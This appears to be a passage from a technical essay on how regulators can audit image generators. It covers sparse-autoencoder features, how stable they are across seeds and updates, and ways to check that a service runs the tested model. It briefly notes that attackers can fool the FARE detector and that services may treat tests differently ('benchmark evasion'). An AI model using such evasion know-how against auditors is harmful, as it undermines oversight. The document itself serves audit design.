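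An examiner can't run the causal test on a concept that is illegal to generate, because a successful test would produce an illegal image. The examiner could still record which features respond to noised versions of lawfully held reference images, much as PAIA measures errors on such images. This would show that the model processes these images distinctively, but not that it could generate them from pure noise.

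### What a missing feature shows

A missing feature is much weaker evidence, because a dictionary can lack a feature for X for many reasons even if the model can depict X. The most common reason is probably that X is rare. If X appears in one picture in 100,000, Surkov and colleagues' 1.5 million prompts would produce about 15 examples. If X covers ten grid positions in each, that makes 150 vectors out of 384 million. Training the autoencoder minimises the average error, and giving X its own feature would hardly reduce it. Even if X had its own feature, Xu and colleagues' search would leave it out, because the search requires examples from 64 different pictures.

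This is a serious problem for an examiner, who is usually looking for content that a company has tried to make rare. An autoencoder trained only on ordinary pictures is least likely to have features for the things the law forbids. *SAeUron* similarly reports that its method can remove some concepts that were absent from its autoencoder's training data, but less accurately.

A concept can also be spread over several features. *Position* (2025), which recommends sparse autoencoders for discovering unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. Ordinary training does not guarantee such features, and *SAEmnesia* argues that SAeUron's autoencoder may split one concept among many of them. *SAEmnesia* adds supervision to tie concepts to features more firmly, but this helps only with concepts listed in advance.

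Take the earlier example of a cigarette concept spread over features for smoke, thin white objects and hands near mouths. Say its direction in the activations is

$$c = 0.60\,f_1 + 0.60\,f_2 + 0.53\,f_3$$

where the three features are at right angles to each other and have length 1. The closest single feature has a similarity of only 0.60 to the cigarette direction. If the examiner had decided to count anything above 0.7 as a match, they would report that the model has no cigarette feature. The model could nonetheless draw cigarettes whenever all three were active.

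The autoencoder also discards some of the activations, and the concept may be in the discarded part or in one of the seven blocks that nobody examined. Surkov and colleagues found that larger dictionaries and more active features reduce the discarded part, but none of their autoencoders eliminated it.

### Would something simpler do?

Sceptics can fairly ask why an examiner should train an autoencoder on hundreds of millions of vectors to look for one concept. A simple probe needs far less. The examiner collects activations $h$ from pictures with and without cigarettes and subtracts the averages:

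$$d = \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{cigarette}] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{no cigarette}]$$

Measuring how far new activations point along the direction $d$ can then detect the concept, and adding $d$ during generation can control it. The number of dictionary items the concept is spread over doesn't matter, since $d$ includes all of them.

The comparisons so far are inconclusive. In Surkov and colleagues' tests, features usually changed the intended part of the picture with less disturbance than copying all the activations did. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a single feature fell short of the full difference in activations even in the best configuration. But using the full difference had an unfair advantage, because it relied on a picture that already showed the target, which an examiner looking for an unknown ability wouldn't have. Xu and colleagues also cite SAEBench, which found that language-model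 autoencoders with better scores on the usual quality measures aren't reliably more useful.

*SCALEX* needs even fewer resources, since it finds directions from text prompts alone, without labelled pictures or retraining. It has detected gender bias in prompts for professions, for example. But a method that starts from a prompt is a poor choice when the examiner suspects the company has disconnected the prompt from the concept.

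A probe can learn something other than the intended concept. If all the cigarette pictures show cafés and none of the others do, $d$ will mostly be a direction for cafés. If the activations have thousands of dimensions and the examiner has only fifty pictures, a trained probe can find a difference between almost any two groups. Testing the probe on new pictures that include cafés without smokers, and comparing it with a second probe trained on randomly shuffled labels, should expose both problems.

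A simple probe or PAIA therefore seems the better first step when the examiner can name and illustrate the concept. Sparse autoencoders are more useful when the examiner doesn't know what to look for. A regulator could scan a newly released model's features for alarming ones, then test those by intervention and, where lawful, by ordinary prompting.

Either way, the examiner needs the weights or something close to them. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) describes companies as refusing to hand over weights because they are trade secrets, and proposes a "grey-box" audit as a compromise. For instance, a company could run a PAIA-style calculation on its own machines and return only the errors. The regulator would have to trust the company to use the right model, but could partly check this by requesting the calculation for some concepts whose results it already knew.

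Known concepts would also help an examiner decide how much weight to give a missing feature. The examiner could list a hundred concepts that the model is known to draw and a hundred that it almost certainly can't, such as characters invented after its release, and search for a feature for each. Suppose the search finds one for 70 of the first group and 5 of the second. If the examiner initially gives the model an even chance of being able to draw a new concept, finding a feature raises that to 93%, while finding none lowers it only to 24%. For a missing feature to lower it to 5%, the search would have to find features for 95 of the hundred drawable concepts. Those concepts should be about as rare as the one in question, because a dictionary with a feature for every breed of dog may have none for a backbench politician.

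## Whether internal features stay the same

Suppose the examiner finds a feature for cigarettes, number 20,417, and confirms that switching it on makes the model draw them. The examiner then runs 10,000 of the company's test prompts, never sees the feature active, and records in the compliance file that feature 20,417 was inactive in all test images. Anyone who relies on that entry a year later assumes that feature 20,417 still corresponds to cigarettes and that another examiner would have found it too.

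These assumptions can fail in four ways. A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed or a different set of training images may produce a dictionary with no cigarette feature. A feature can also be active at one denoising step and inactive at the next. Finally, the company may update the model, leaving the examiner with a dictionary for a version that customers no longer use.

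### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the items in a dictionary is arbitrary, so comparing item 1 of one dictionary with item 1 of another would be pointless. Researchers instead give each item a different partner in the other dictionary, choose the pairing with the greatest total similarity, and average the result:

$$S(D,D') = \max_{\pi}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)}\big)$$

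Here $d_i$ is an item of the first dictionary and $d'_{\pi(i)}$ is its partner in the second. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing.

Take two dictionaries of three items each, with these invented cosines.

| Dictionary A | Item 1 of B | Item 2 of B | Item 3 of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
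| Brick | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Cigarette | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best pairing puts smoke with item 1, brick with item 2 and cigarette with item 3, for a total of 2.10 and an average of 0.70. Cigarette is closer to item 1 than to item 3, but pairing it with item 1 would leave smoke with item 3 and cut the total to 1.70.

B has close copies of smoke and brick but nothing for cigarettes, which the average of 0.70 does not show, so an examiner should look at the score of the particular feature in the file. Some researchers drop the one-to-one rule and match each item to its nearest neighbour. Here that would raise the average to 0.82, because item 1 would count twice.

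### What a different seed changes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same text in the same order and changing only the random seed. An autoencoder stores two vectors for each feature, a dictionary vector that represents the feature and an encoder vector that determines when it becomes active. They matched the features once by each kind of vector, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42% of the roughly 33,000 features were shared. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

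After seven more autoencoders were trained on Pythia, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features had clear and accurate descriptions, so they weren't just noise. An examiner who trains only one autoencoder will probably miss features that another run would have found.

Song and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue in *Position* that researchers should treat consistency as a basic requirement. On the same language model, their best autoencoders reached an average similarity of 0.80 between seeds. The two results are compatible, because an average of 0.80 can include many features that would fail Paulo and Belrose's test. Song and colleagues also used a smaller dictionary and a different layer, and picked the training settings that gave the best agreement.

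The features an examiner cares about are probably less similar across seeds than that average. When Song and colleagues grouped features by how often they were active, the 33 most common had an average similarity of 0.96 across seeds, while the 127 rarest had only 0.51. Matched features with low similarity also usually represented different concepts. A language model compared their descriptions and rated their similarity in meaning 8.3 out of 10 when the cosine similarity was above 0.58, but 1.7 when it was below about 0.11.

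In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, another small language model, and estimated how often each feature reappears when training is repeated with a new random seed. Features reappeared about 75% of the time on average, but few were close to that average. Many reappeared almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did.

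If a feature has a 30% chance of appearing in each new dictionary, nine independent dictionaries will all lack it only 4% of the time. If the chance is 5%, they will all lack it 63% of the time. Training more dictionaries therefore helps find moderately unstable features but does little for the least stable ones.

As a group, the unstable features in GPT-2 occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. Two dictionaries of an image generator might likewise both cover smoke, thin white objects and hands near mouths, but with different boundaries between features. An examiner could then compare the regions that groups of features cover, even if no single feature had a good match.

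Removing the unstable features also had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. They could still be important, because the effect is an average over ordinary text, and rare concepts have little influence on that average.

All of these percentages come from language models, where the least stable features often respond to word fragments or punctuation. Pictures have nothing closely equivalent, so the percentages may not apply to image generators.

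The underlying problem does occur in vision models. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on ImageNet photographs as processed by DINOv2 and several other vision networks. A common type of autoencoder scored only 0.54 on DINOv2 over four runs with different seeds. They suggest, as a first approximation, that about half the concepts survive a change of seed and the rest are new. The same average could also mean that nearly all survive in a distorted form.

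### When two matched features do different things

Two features can point in the same direction and still be active on different parts of a picture. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore tested whether matched features have the same effect on a vision network's output. Li removed a feature's contribution from one layer of the network, separately removed the contribution of its match in another seed's dictionary, and compared the resulting changes in output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first.

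The pass rate was 12% at a middle layer of DINOv2, 41% at a late layer of SigLIP (another vision network), and 70% at a late layer of DINOv2 with a dictionary half the size. When Li shuffled the matches, no pair passed, so these results aren't due to chance. But at the middle layer of DINOv2, only 8% of features passed with their matches in all four other dictionaries.

The usual cut-off of 0.7 was too lenient. At that middle layer, 512 pairs exceeded it for both the dictionary items and the encoder vectors, but 208 of them failed. A much stricter rule, with a cut-off of 0.96 for the dictionary items and 0.71 for the encoder vectors, predicted the outcome correctly for at least 96% of pairs in each setting. Li's predictions were even better when they compared what the two features add to the activations on real images. An examiner could use that comparison to screen thousands of pairs with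 little compute, then run the full removal test on the few that matter.

### Tying features to real images

Fel and colleagues tried to make dictionaries steadier by restricting where their items can lie. They sorted the activations from real images into 32,000 clusters and took the centre of each one. In their archetypal dictionaries, every item is a weighted average of these centres, plus a small deviation:

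$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

$C$ contains the centres. Each row of $W$ contains one item's weights, which can't be negative and must add up to 1. $\Lambda$ contains the deviations, whose size has a fixed limit. If one centre represents brick and another ivy, an item can lie anywhere between them, but it can't point in a direction far from all real images.

Requiring each dictionary item to stay close to a blend of the supplied images raised the stability score on DINOv2 from 0.54 to 0.93. The dictionary explained 89.3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89.5% for an ordinary one, so the requirement seemed to sacrifice almost no accuracy. It may still be a drawback for an examiner, because the dictionary is unlikely to include an item for a concept missing from those images.

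Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that the stability comes mainly from the shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' method, every run begins with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so two dictionaries are identical before training starts. Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary autoencoder the same starting point and compared the results on DINOv2 activations from photographs of rabbits.

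| Type of dictionary | Average similarity between two runs | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.57 | 57% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 54% |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.93 | 57% |

The ordinary dictionary with a shared start was more stable than the archetypal one and explained slightly more. In a second experiment, on Pythia, the archetypal dictionaries also had random starts. The average distance (1 minus the cosine) from each dictionary item to the nearest one in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training. For ordinary dictionaries it fell to 0.17, so the restriction slowed convergence.

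Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where two runs start apart and converge. Two examiners who begin with the same draft list of concepts will probably finish with similar lists whatever the model contains. If they begin with different lists and finish with the same one, the model's activations must have influenced the result.

Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with cosine similarity as a measure. If all the activations lie far from zero in one direction, every item points roughly that way and the cosines are misleadingly high. Subtracting the mean reduced the average similarity between the DINOv2 cluster centres from 0.30 to about zero. An examiner should also subtract the mean before matching dictionaries.

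Their experiments were small, with one class of photographs and one set of training settings, so archetypal dictionaries may still help in other conditions. Bohacek and colleagues used one to compare real and generated images. A shared starting point is practical for that purpose because two regulators who use it can compare their numbered features directly, but their agreement isn't evidence that they have found the concepts the model really uses.

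Researchers are still looking for alternatives. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, proposes ConSDL, a method that aims to find the same concepts on every run.

### Different images, different denoising steps

Fel and colleagues found that changing as little as 5% or 10% of the training images can alter a model's internal features about as much as changing the seed.

How often a concept appears in the data matters especially. Song and colleagues created artificial data from a known list of concepts, which was far longer than the dictionary's list of items. The number of items a group of concepts received was roughly proportional to $p^{1.4}$, where $p$ is how often the group occurred. A group ten times rarer than another therefore got about a twenty-fifth as many items. If the same holds for images, an examiner who wants a reliable cigarette feature should add plenty of lawful smoking pictures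 to the training data. If a second examiner trained a dictionary on holiday photographs and found no such feature, that would not be fair grounds for disputing the first examiner's result.

An examiner has to check whether the dictionary still fits the activations as denoising proceeds, and whether the same features stay active. Surkov and colleagues trained their dictionaries on SDXL Turbo's one-step generation, then applied them to four-step generation. The dictionaries still explained a large share of the variation at every step. The active features changed quickly at first, then stayed much the same from one step to the next.

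Even when neighbouring steps have similar features, small changes between them can add up. Suppose the pattern of active features at each step has a cosine of 0.95 with the pattern one step earlier, an angle of about 18 degrees. Five such changes in the same direction would total about 90 degrees, leaving the final pattern with almost nothing in common with the original. An examiner should therefore also compare early steps directly with late ones.

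*DifFRACT* (2026) reports that a diffusion transformer's activations shift as denoising proceeds. It uses transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. Without the step number as an input, the transcoders for the text part of the model have twice the error or need several times as many active features. A dictionary that ignores the step number may therefore be much less accurate on one part of a model than on another.

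*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* trains separate dictionaries for different denoising steps, while *SAeUron* trains a single dictionary on activations from all steps. *SharedSAE* (2026) extends the single dictionary to several blocks of the network. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* describes the whole denoising process with one set of features, each with its own time course.

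If different steps use separate dictionaries, feature 812 at step 10 has no connection with feature 812 at step 20 unless somebody matches them. A shared dictionary gives the number the same meaning throughout, but the feature may be active for only a few steps, so an examiner who finds it inactive may just have looked at the wrong step.

These studies of image generators deal with steps, and the seed comparisons above deal with language models and vision encoders. Until someone trains a generator's dictionary with several seeds and matches the results, an examiner would have to measure the variation between seeds in each audit.

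### When the company updates the model

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, measured how updating a model affects a dictionary of its features. They trained the dictionary on CLIP's image encoder, fine-tuned CLIP to classify ImageNet pictures, and applied the original dictionary to the fine-tuned versions.

| Version of CLIP | Variation the old dictionary leaves unexplained | Original features preserved |
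|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned with a penalty on changes to the activations | 23% | 67% |
| Original and fine-tuned parameters averaged | 65% | 43% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 128% | 19% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the dictionary's reconstructions were worse than always predicting zero, which is why the figure exceeds 100%. An examiner who measured this would at least know that the dictionary no longer fitted. The version with the penalty is more likely to mislead an examiner, because the old dictionary fitted it almost as well as it fitted the original model, even though a third of the features had changed. A good fit therefore doesn't establish that the features in a compliance file are still active or inactive as before.

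CLIP is not an image generator, and turning it into a classifier is a bigger change than many updates. Fine-tuning can disrupt a dictionary much less. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that training a language model on mathematical problems mainly affected a small subset of its features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), also on a language model, keeps the original dictionary fixed and treats any change in its features as a real change in the model. That is reasonable while the dictionary still fits, but in the worst CLIP case the feature labels could no longer explain the change, even though it would be real.

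Another approach is to train a shared dictionary, called a crosscoder, on the old and new models together, so that features have the same numbering in both from the start. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report in *Delta-Crosscoder* that existing crosscoders struggle when fine-tuning changes only one narrow behaviour. This is a serious weakness for an examiner, because an add-on that teaches a model one forbidden concept makes that kind of change. Their version gives extra weight to differences between the two models. It found the features responsible for the new behaviour in ten test cases, all of them language models.

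### Do different models share features?

If unrelated models used the same features, an examiner could worry less about updates. There is some evidence of shared features, but it comes from two closely related models, SDXL and its compressed version, SDXL Turbo. Surkov and colleagues' feature dictionaries, trained on SDXL Turbo, also worked on SDXL without further training, even when SDXL took 20 steps to make a picture. Switching on individual features changed SDXL's pictures in recognisable ways.

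*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one autoencoder on several vision models. The autoencoder turns one model's activations into a list of active concepts, then uses that list to reconstruct the activations of all the models. If a concept for brick helps to reconstruct every model's activations, the models probably all represent brick in some form. However, as Li points out, training one autoencoder on all the models aligns their concepts by construction. It doesn't establish that dictionaries trained separately would agree.

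Models may mainly share features for common concepts, which would help reconcile the evidence for shared features with the evidence for instability. Li cites earlier work on SigLIP in which the most active features of five dictionaries were stable, and the language-model studies also found that frequent features reappear most reliably. Two generators may well both have a feature for dogs, but this is little help with a concept that one company removed and another left in, because the models should differ there. An examiner can use another model's feature to start a search, but not as a finding about the model being examined.

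### What to repeat after an update

The company fine-tunes its model on watercolours and releases a second version. When the examiner applies the old dictionary, feature 20,417 is again inactive in all 10,000 images. The model may still draw no cigarettes for those prompts, but its activations may also have shifted so far that the feature would stay inactive even if the model were drawing them.

The examiner can start by measuring how much variation the old dictionary leaves unexplained in the new model, which takes little work. If the figure has risen from 11% to 40%, the old entry is no longer reliable. If it has hardly changed, the examiner still has to add noise to some lawful photographs of cigarettes, run them through the model, and check that feature 20,417 responds as it did before. The last check is to switch the feature on and see whether cigarettes appear in the picture.

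If any of these checks fails, the examiner needs new dictionaries trained on the new version with several seeds. They should look for the cigarette feature in each dictionary and report how many have it, because "found in two of five dictionaries" is far more informative than a feature number alone. They should also use the same steps and blocks of the network as the original test, or they won't know whether the model changed or the method did.

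The prompt tests also need repeating even if every internal check succeeds. Suriyakumar and colleagues found in experiments that training on unrelated pictures can bring a removed concept back. The concept might return through features that were never in the file.

### Would a stable feature be enough?

A positive finding doesn't need a stable feature. If switching a feature on makes the model draw a cigarette, the picture proves that the model can depict one, even if training the dictionary with any other seed would not have produced that feature. Other examiners can reproduce the result with the same dictionary and settings. Stability matters when the examiner compares versions or draws a conclusion from a feature staying inactive.

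Stability is not enough, because a feature that reappears under every seed can still respond to ashtrays rather than to smoking itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends testing a feature's necessity, sufficiency and specificity. The examiner tests necessity by switching the feature off and sufficiency by switching it on. The feature is specific if its effect matches the concept without adding other objects, such as beer glasses.

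For the compliance file, it matters most whether the model can draw cigarettes without feature 20,417. If it can, the feature's inactivity is weak evidence of compliance. A test that finds the feature necessary strengthens that evidence, but only for the prompts the examiner tried.

The examiner would also need a dictionary that covers every way the model might represent cigarettes before concluding that it can't depict them. No one can count the concepts a dictionary lacks. Even the archetypal dictionary for DINOv2 left more than a tenth of the variation unexplained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that several dictionaries may describe the same activations equally well, so researchers should treat a dictionary as one valid approximation and not as the true list of concepts.

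Instability does not prove that a dictionary is wrong. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial tests, the dictionary had 160 items for 80 real concepts. The learned items matched the real concepts with an average similarity of 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because each had spare items and could represent the same concept in more than one way. A company could fairly object if a regulator rejected its evidence only because a second dictionary looked different.

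Some researchers think a dictionary only needs to be useful, and that demanding consistency distracts from exploring what models do. Song and colleagues accept single training runs for exploration but want consistency measured when features support safety claims. The same division seems right for regulators. An inspector can follow up any feature that looks alarming, but a company that cites an inactive feature as evidence of compliance should have to report how often that feature reappears when the dictionary is retrained with other random seeds.

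It would help to base the compliance file on pictures as well as feature numbers. The examiner could keep a fixed set of lawful reference pictures, some with cigarettes and some with pencils or chalk, and record how the model responds to each. After an update, another examiner could run the same pictures through the new version and compare the responses, even if the new version had none of the old features.

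## Whether the system tested is the system people use

Examiners can repeat their tests after an update only if they know it happened. Yao and Juarez (2026) note in *FARE* that a commercial service may change its model without giving outsiders a version label they can verify. A careful report on whether a service will depict cigarettes could therefore describe a model that customers stopped using a month after the report was finished.

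The company can also alter what customers get without changing the model. The operator of the drawing service for schools might loosen the prompt filter for a publisher that needs pictures of wartime Paris, or apply stricter rules in one country than in another. Real services vary by access route and account type. DALL·E 3 was stricter on the web than through the programming interface, and X limited Grok's image feature to paying users. A test result therefore applies to one access route, account type, country and date, and the examiner should record all four.

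Operators may also change the system to save money. Yao and Juarez list cheaper models, compressed parameters and fewer denoising steps as ways to do this. An operator might make such changes only at busy times, so that only some customers get the tested model.

External tests are less reliable if the service treats them differently from ordinary requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), which studies language model services, includes "benchmark evasion" among its scenarios. The different treatment may also be unintentional, since an account with special research access may have different settings. The general remedy is to test the service as an ordinary customer and compare the results with those of volunteers using their own accounts.

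### Comparing two endpoints

An endpoint is an address to which software sends requests. The examiner may want to compare the same endpoint in January and June, or two endpoints on the same day. Because each picture starts from different noise, the examiner has to compare collections of pictures instead of individual ones.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out how to do this for language models. They send the same prompts to both endpoints, measure the distance between the two sets of answers, and calculate how often chance would produce a distance that large. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

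$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two outputs from the first endpoint, $y$ and $y'$ are two from the second, and $k$ measures how similar two outputs are. Only pairs of outputs for the same prompt count. For pictures, $k$ can compare the vectors that DINOv2 produces. For example, *Why Flat Drafts Stay Flat* (2026) compares generated images with 1,000 photographs using $k(x,y) = (x^\top y/p + 1)^3$, where $p$ is the number of entries in each vector.

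Suppose the examiner requests pictures of a bicycle in January and again in June. The average similarities below are invented.

| What happened | Within January | Within June | January to June | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The bicycles look different | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| The bicycles vary less | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

In the last row, every bicycle picture from June may be perfectly good, so an examiner who judged the pictures one at a time would miss the change.

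Two samples rarely give an MMD of exactly zero, even when they come from the same system, so the examiner needs to know how large an MMD chance can produce. One way is to pool the pictures for each prompt, divide them at random into two new groups, recompute the MMD, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give an MMD as large as the original one, chance is an unlikely explanation. If there is only one prompt, three pictures from each endpoint are too few. Six pictures can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance 10% of the time.

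Gao and colleagues' test typically detected compressed or watermarked language models 77% of the time, using an average of ten answers to each of 25 prompts, with a 5% false-alarm rate. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints that claimed to run Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One company's Llama endpoint gave answers that differed from the real Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5's did.

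The test also detected fine-tuning on unrelated material. A little training on computer code changed a model's continuations of Wikipedia articles enough to be detected. Harmless prompts might therefore help an examiner detect an unrelated update that could bring back a removed concept.

The test can find a difference even when the service has not become less safe, and two endpoints can pass while running different models because the test covers only the sampled prompts. For that reason, *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of language models, warns against treating a pass as a certificate of faithful service. Honest differences in configuration can also cause a failure. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for them when testing text services. It kept false alarms at or below 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints, and in 13 of 16 settings it had at least a 69% chance of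 detecting that another model was writing a tenth of the answers.

### Tests made for image generators

Gao and colleagues left image models to future work. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultShift*, have since compared 14 pairs of image generators, each consisting of a slow model and the faster one that might replace it. They prompted both for the same objects, generated 64 pictures per prompt, and had a vision-language model record details that the prompt left open, mainly colour. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of pictures in colour $k$, the distance is

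$$\text{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

The difference in colour between the two sets is the share of pictures that would have to change colour for the sets to match. After a correction for chance, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.30. Two of the fast models produced fewer grey objects and more in warm colours, while a third did the opposite. Changes in the usual scores for quality and variety explained less than 5% of the differences in colour, so an operator could check those scores and still miss the differences.

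Naming the colour in the prompt reduced the gap by 74% to 90%. An examiner who sends only explicit requests may therefore overlook changes in what a model adds on its own, which could include cigarettes in a café. (Yin and colleagues tested colour, background, lighting and viewpoint, so this is an extrapolation.)

In simulations with 64 pictures per prompt, two identical models had an average raw distance of about 0.20, and a test on the raw distance wrongly found a difference between them 98% of the time. Correcting the distance for chance reduced the false alarm rate to 56%. A third version of the distance, which uses half the pictures to find the direction of each change and the other half to measure it, reduced the rate to 5%.

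Yao and Juarez's method, FARE, can check a single picture. While the company is cooperating, the examiner generates 100,000 pictures with the approved system and trains a detector on the faint pixel patterns it leaves. The detector divides a picture into patches, scores each one, and averages the scores of the most suspicious patches. The examiner then uses another 10,000 pictures from the approved system to set a threshold that wrongly flags about 1% of them.

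| Change after approval | Share of pictures flagged |
|---|---|
| Another version of Stable Diffusion | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 10 denoising steps instead of 20 | 80.9% |
| The same model with 5 steps | 98.3% |
| The same model, mildly compressed | 86.4% |
| The same model, heavily compressed | 98.3% |

FARE would flag one picture in a hundred even if the model had not changed, so one flagged picture is weak evidence of a swap. If another version of Stable Diffusion made one picture in ten, FARE would flag about ten in a hundred. Averaging the scores of five pictures detected 98% of changes between versions of Stable Diffusion at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 62% for single pictures.

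FARE is less dependable against a determined operator. Attackers who knew the detector's parameters got fewer than 1% of flagged pictures accepted when their alterations had to be nearly invisible. Without that limit, they got 78% accepted in one set of tests. Yao and Juarez didn't test a commercial service. Their rules allow no changes, so each legitimate update would require about 110,000 new pictures, which would take roughly nine days to generate on one graphics processor at the speed Bohacek and colleagues reported.

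A filter determines which pictures reach the customer, but it doesn't necessarily leave a pattern in them, so FARE probably wouldn't detect that an operator had loosened the filter. Yin and colleagues likewise exclude blocked pictures from their distances, so the examiner has to compare refusals separately. If the service blocks 40 of 500 prompts in January and 70 in June, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 400 comparisons.

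*Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses prompts that the model's owner supplies. Given one of these prompts, the real model draws one subject in some pictures and a second subject in others, while other models tend to draw the same one every time. A customer generates ten pictures and accepts the service as genuine if they vary between the two subjects at least as much as pictures from the owner's copy did.

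Zhao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.96 on five open models, but their percentages imply only 25 comparisons, one of which was wrong. The rule also doesn't account for chance. If a model draws each subject half the time, and the owner and the customer each generate ten new pictures, the customer will reject the genuine model about 35% of the time. A real audit would need more pictures and some tolerance for random differences.

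Other methods are better at identifying a model's family than its exact version. In one comparison in *CSF* (2026), a fast version of FLUX was closer to the original FLUX (0.49) than to Kandinsky (0.78). *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) found that an earlier method mistook Stable Diffusion 2.1 for version 1.4. An examiner usually needs the exact version, because two versions from the same family can differ on the concept being tested. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) compares six commercial services using DINOv2, but these services alter an uploaded picture.

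### Fingerprints and proofs

If the company cooperates, an examiner can replace some of this statistical evidence with cryptography. Most simply, the company can publish a fingerprint of its weights by running the file through a hash function, which returns a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single parameter gives a completely different one. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights.

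If a company publishes a fingerprint of its model file, a string computed from the file's contents, an examiner with access to the weights can confirm that they tested that file. Customers can't check a model on someone else's server, so the fingerprint doesn't show them which model the service runs. It also doesn't cover the filters and settings unless the company fingerprints those too. A mismatch may not mean that the parameters differ, since saving the same parameters in a different format also changes the fingerprint.

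A zero-knowledge proof can link a particular picture to the fingerprint. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how such proofs work for neural networks. The company first commits to its weights. It then rewrites the network's calculations as equations in whole numbers, runs them, and commits to every intermediate result. Random challenges test whether the equations hold, and a company that had used different weights would fail with overwhelming probability. The examiner can check the proof in seconds or less, without learning the weights.

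Making the proof is the slow part. Xia and colleagues report that it takes nearly 15 minutes for one pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) can prove the calculations in each part of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, but it used a one-token prompt and a 4 by 4 latent, which corresponds to a picture 32 pixels wide. A picture 1,024 pixels wide needs a latent with 1,024 times as many positions, and the network has to process them all at every denoising step.

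Published proving speeds for language models allow a rough estimate for a full-size image model. According to *Sable* (2026), an earlier system called zkLLM needs 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, and Sable itself needs 0.48 to 0.75. An image model might have 10 billion parameters, divide a picture into 4,096 patches and use 20 steps. If a patch takes as long as a token, one proof would take about seven hours with zkLLM and seven to ten minutes with Sable. Guidance would double both figures if the network runs twice per step. Sable was tested on a faster graphics processor than zkLLM. It also doesn't hide the weights yet, so a company that wants to keep its model secret can't use it.

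Even at ten minutes each, proofs for every picture would be far too slow for a service that makes a million pictures a day. An examiner could instead require proofs only for pictures chosen at random after customers have received them. If another model had made 5% of the pictures, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. The company would have to keep the prompt, seed and settings for every picture until the examiner had chosen.

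Proofs that require less computation tend to establish less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) spot-checks the calculation, which reduces the proving time for a language model from 388 seconds to milliseconds. But its method assumes that different models leave distinguishable traces, and it reveals some of the weights. *ZK-WAGON* (2025) links proofs to generated images, but the proofs cover only selected layers of the model.

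The examiner also has to check what a proof covers. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that proving a later rerun of a language model, in simplified arithmetic, isn't evidence that the original run took place. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to cover the calculation a live text service actually ran, including any hidden prompts. An image service would need a proof with the same coverage, because an operator can change the result by rewriting the customer's request before the image model receives it.

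### Proving facts about hidden training data

A company can in principle prove something about its training data without showing the data to anyone. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol for doing this. The company first publishes commitments to its dataset, then proves each training step and commits to the final weights. An examiner can then specify a calculation on the data or weights, and the company returns the answer with a proof that it ran the calculation correctly.

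For the school service, the company could run a cigarette detector over all the training pictures and count the hits. It might report "0" with a valid proof, without showing anyone outside the pictures. The proof of training is essential because otherwise the company could commit to a clean dataset that it never used.

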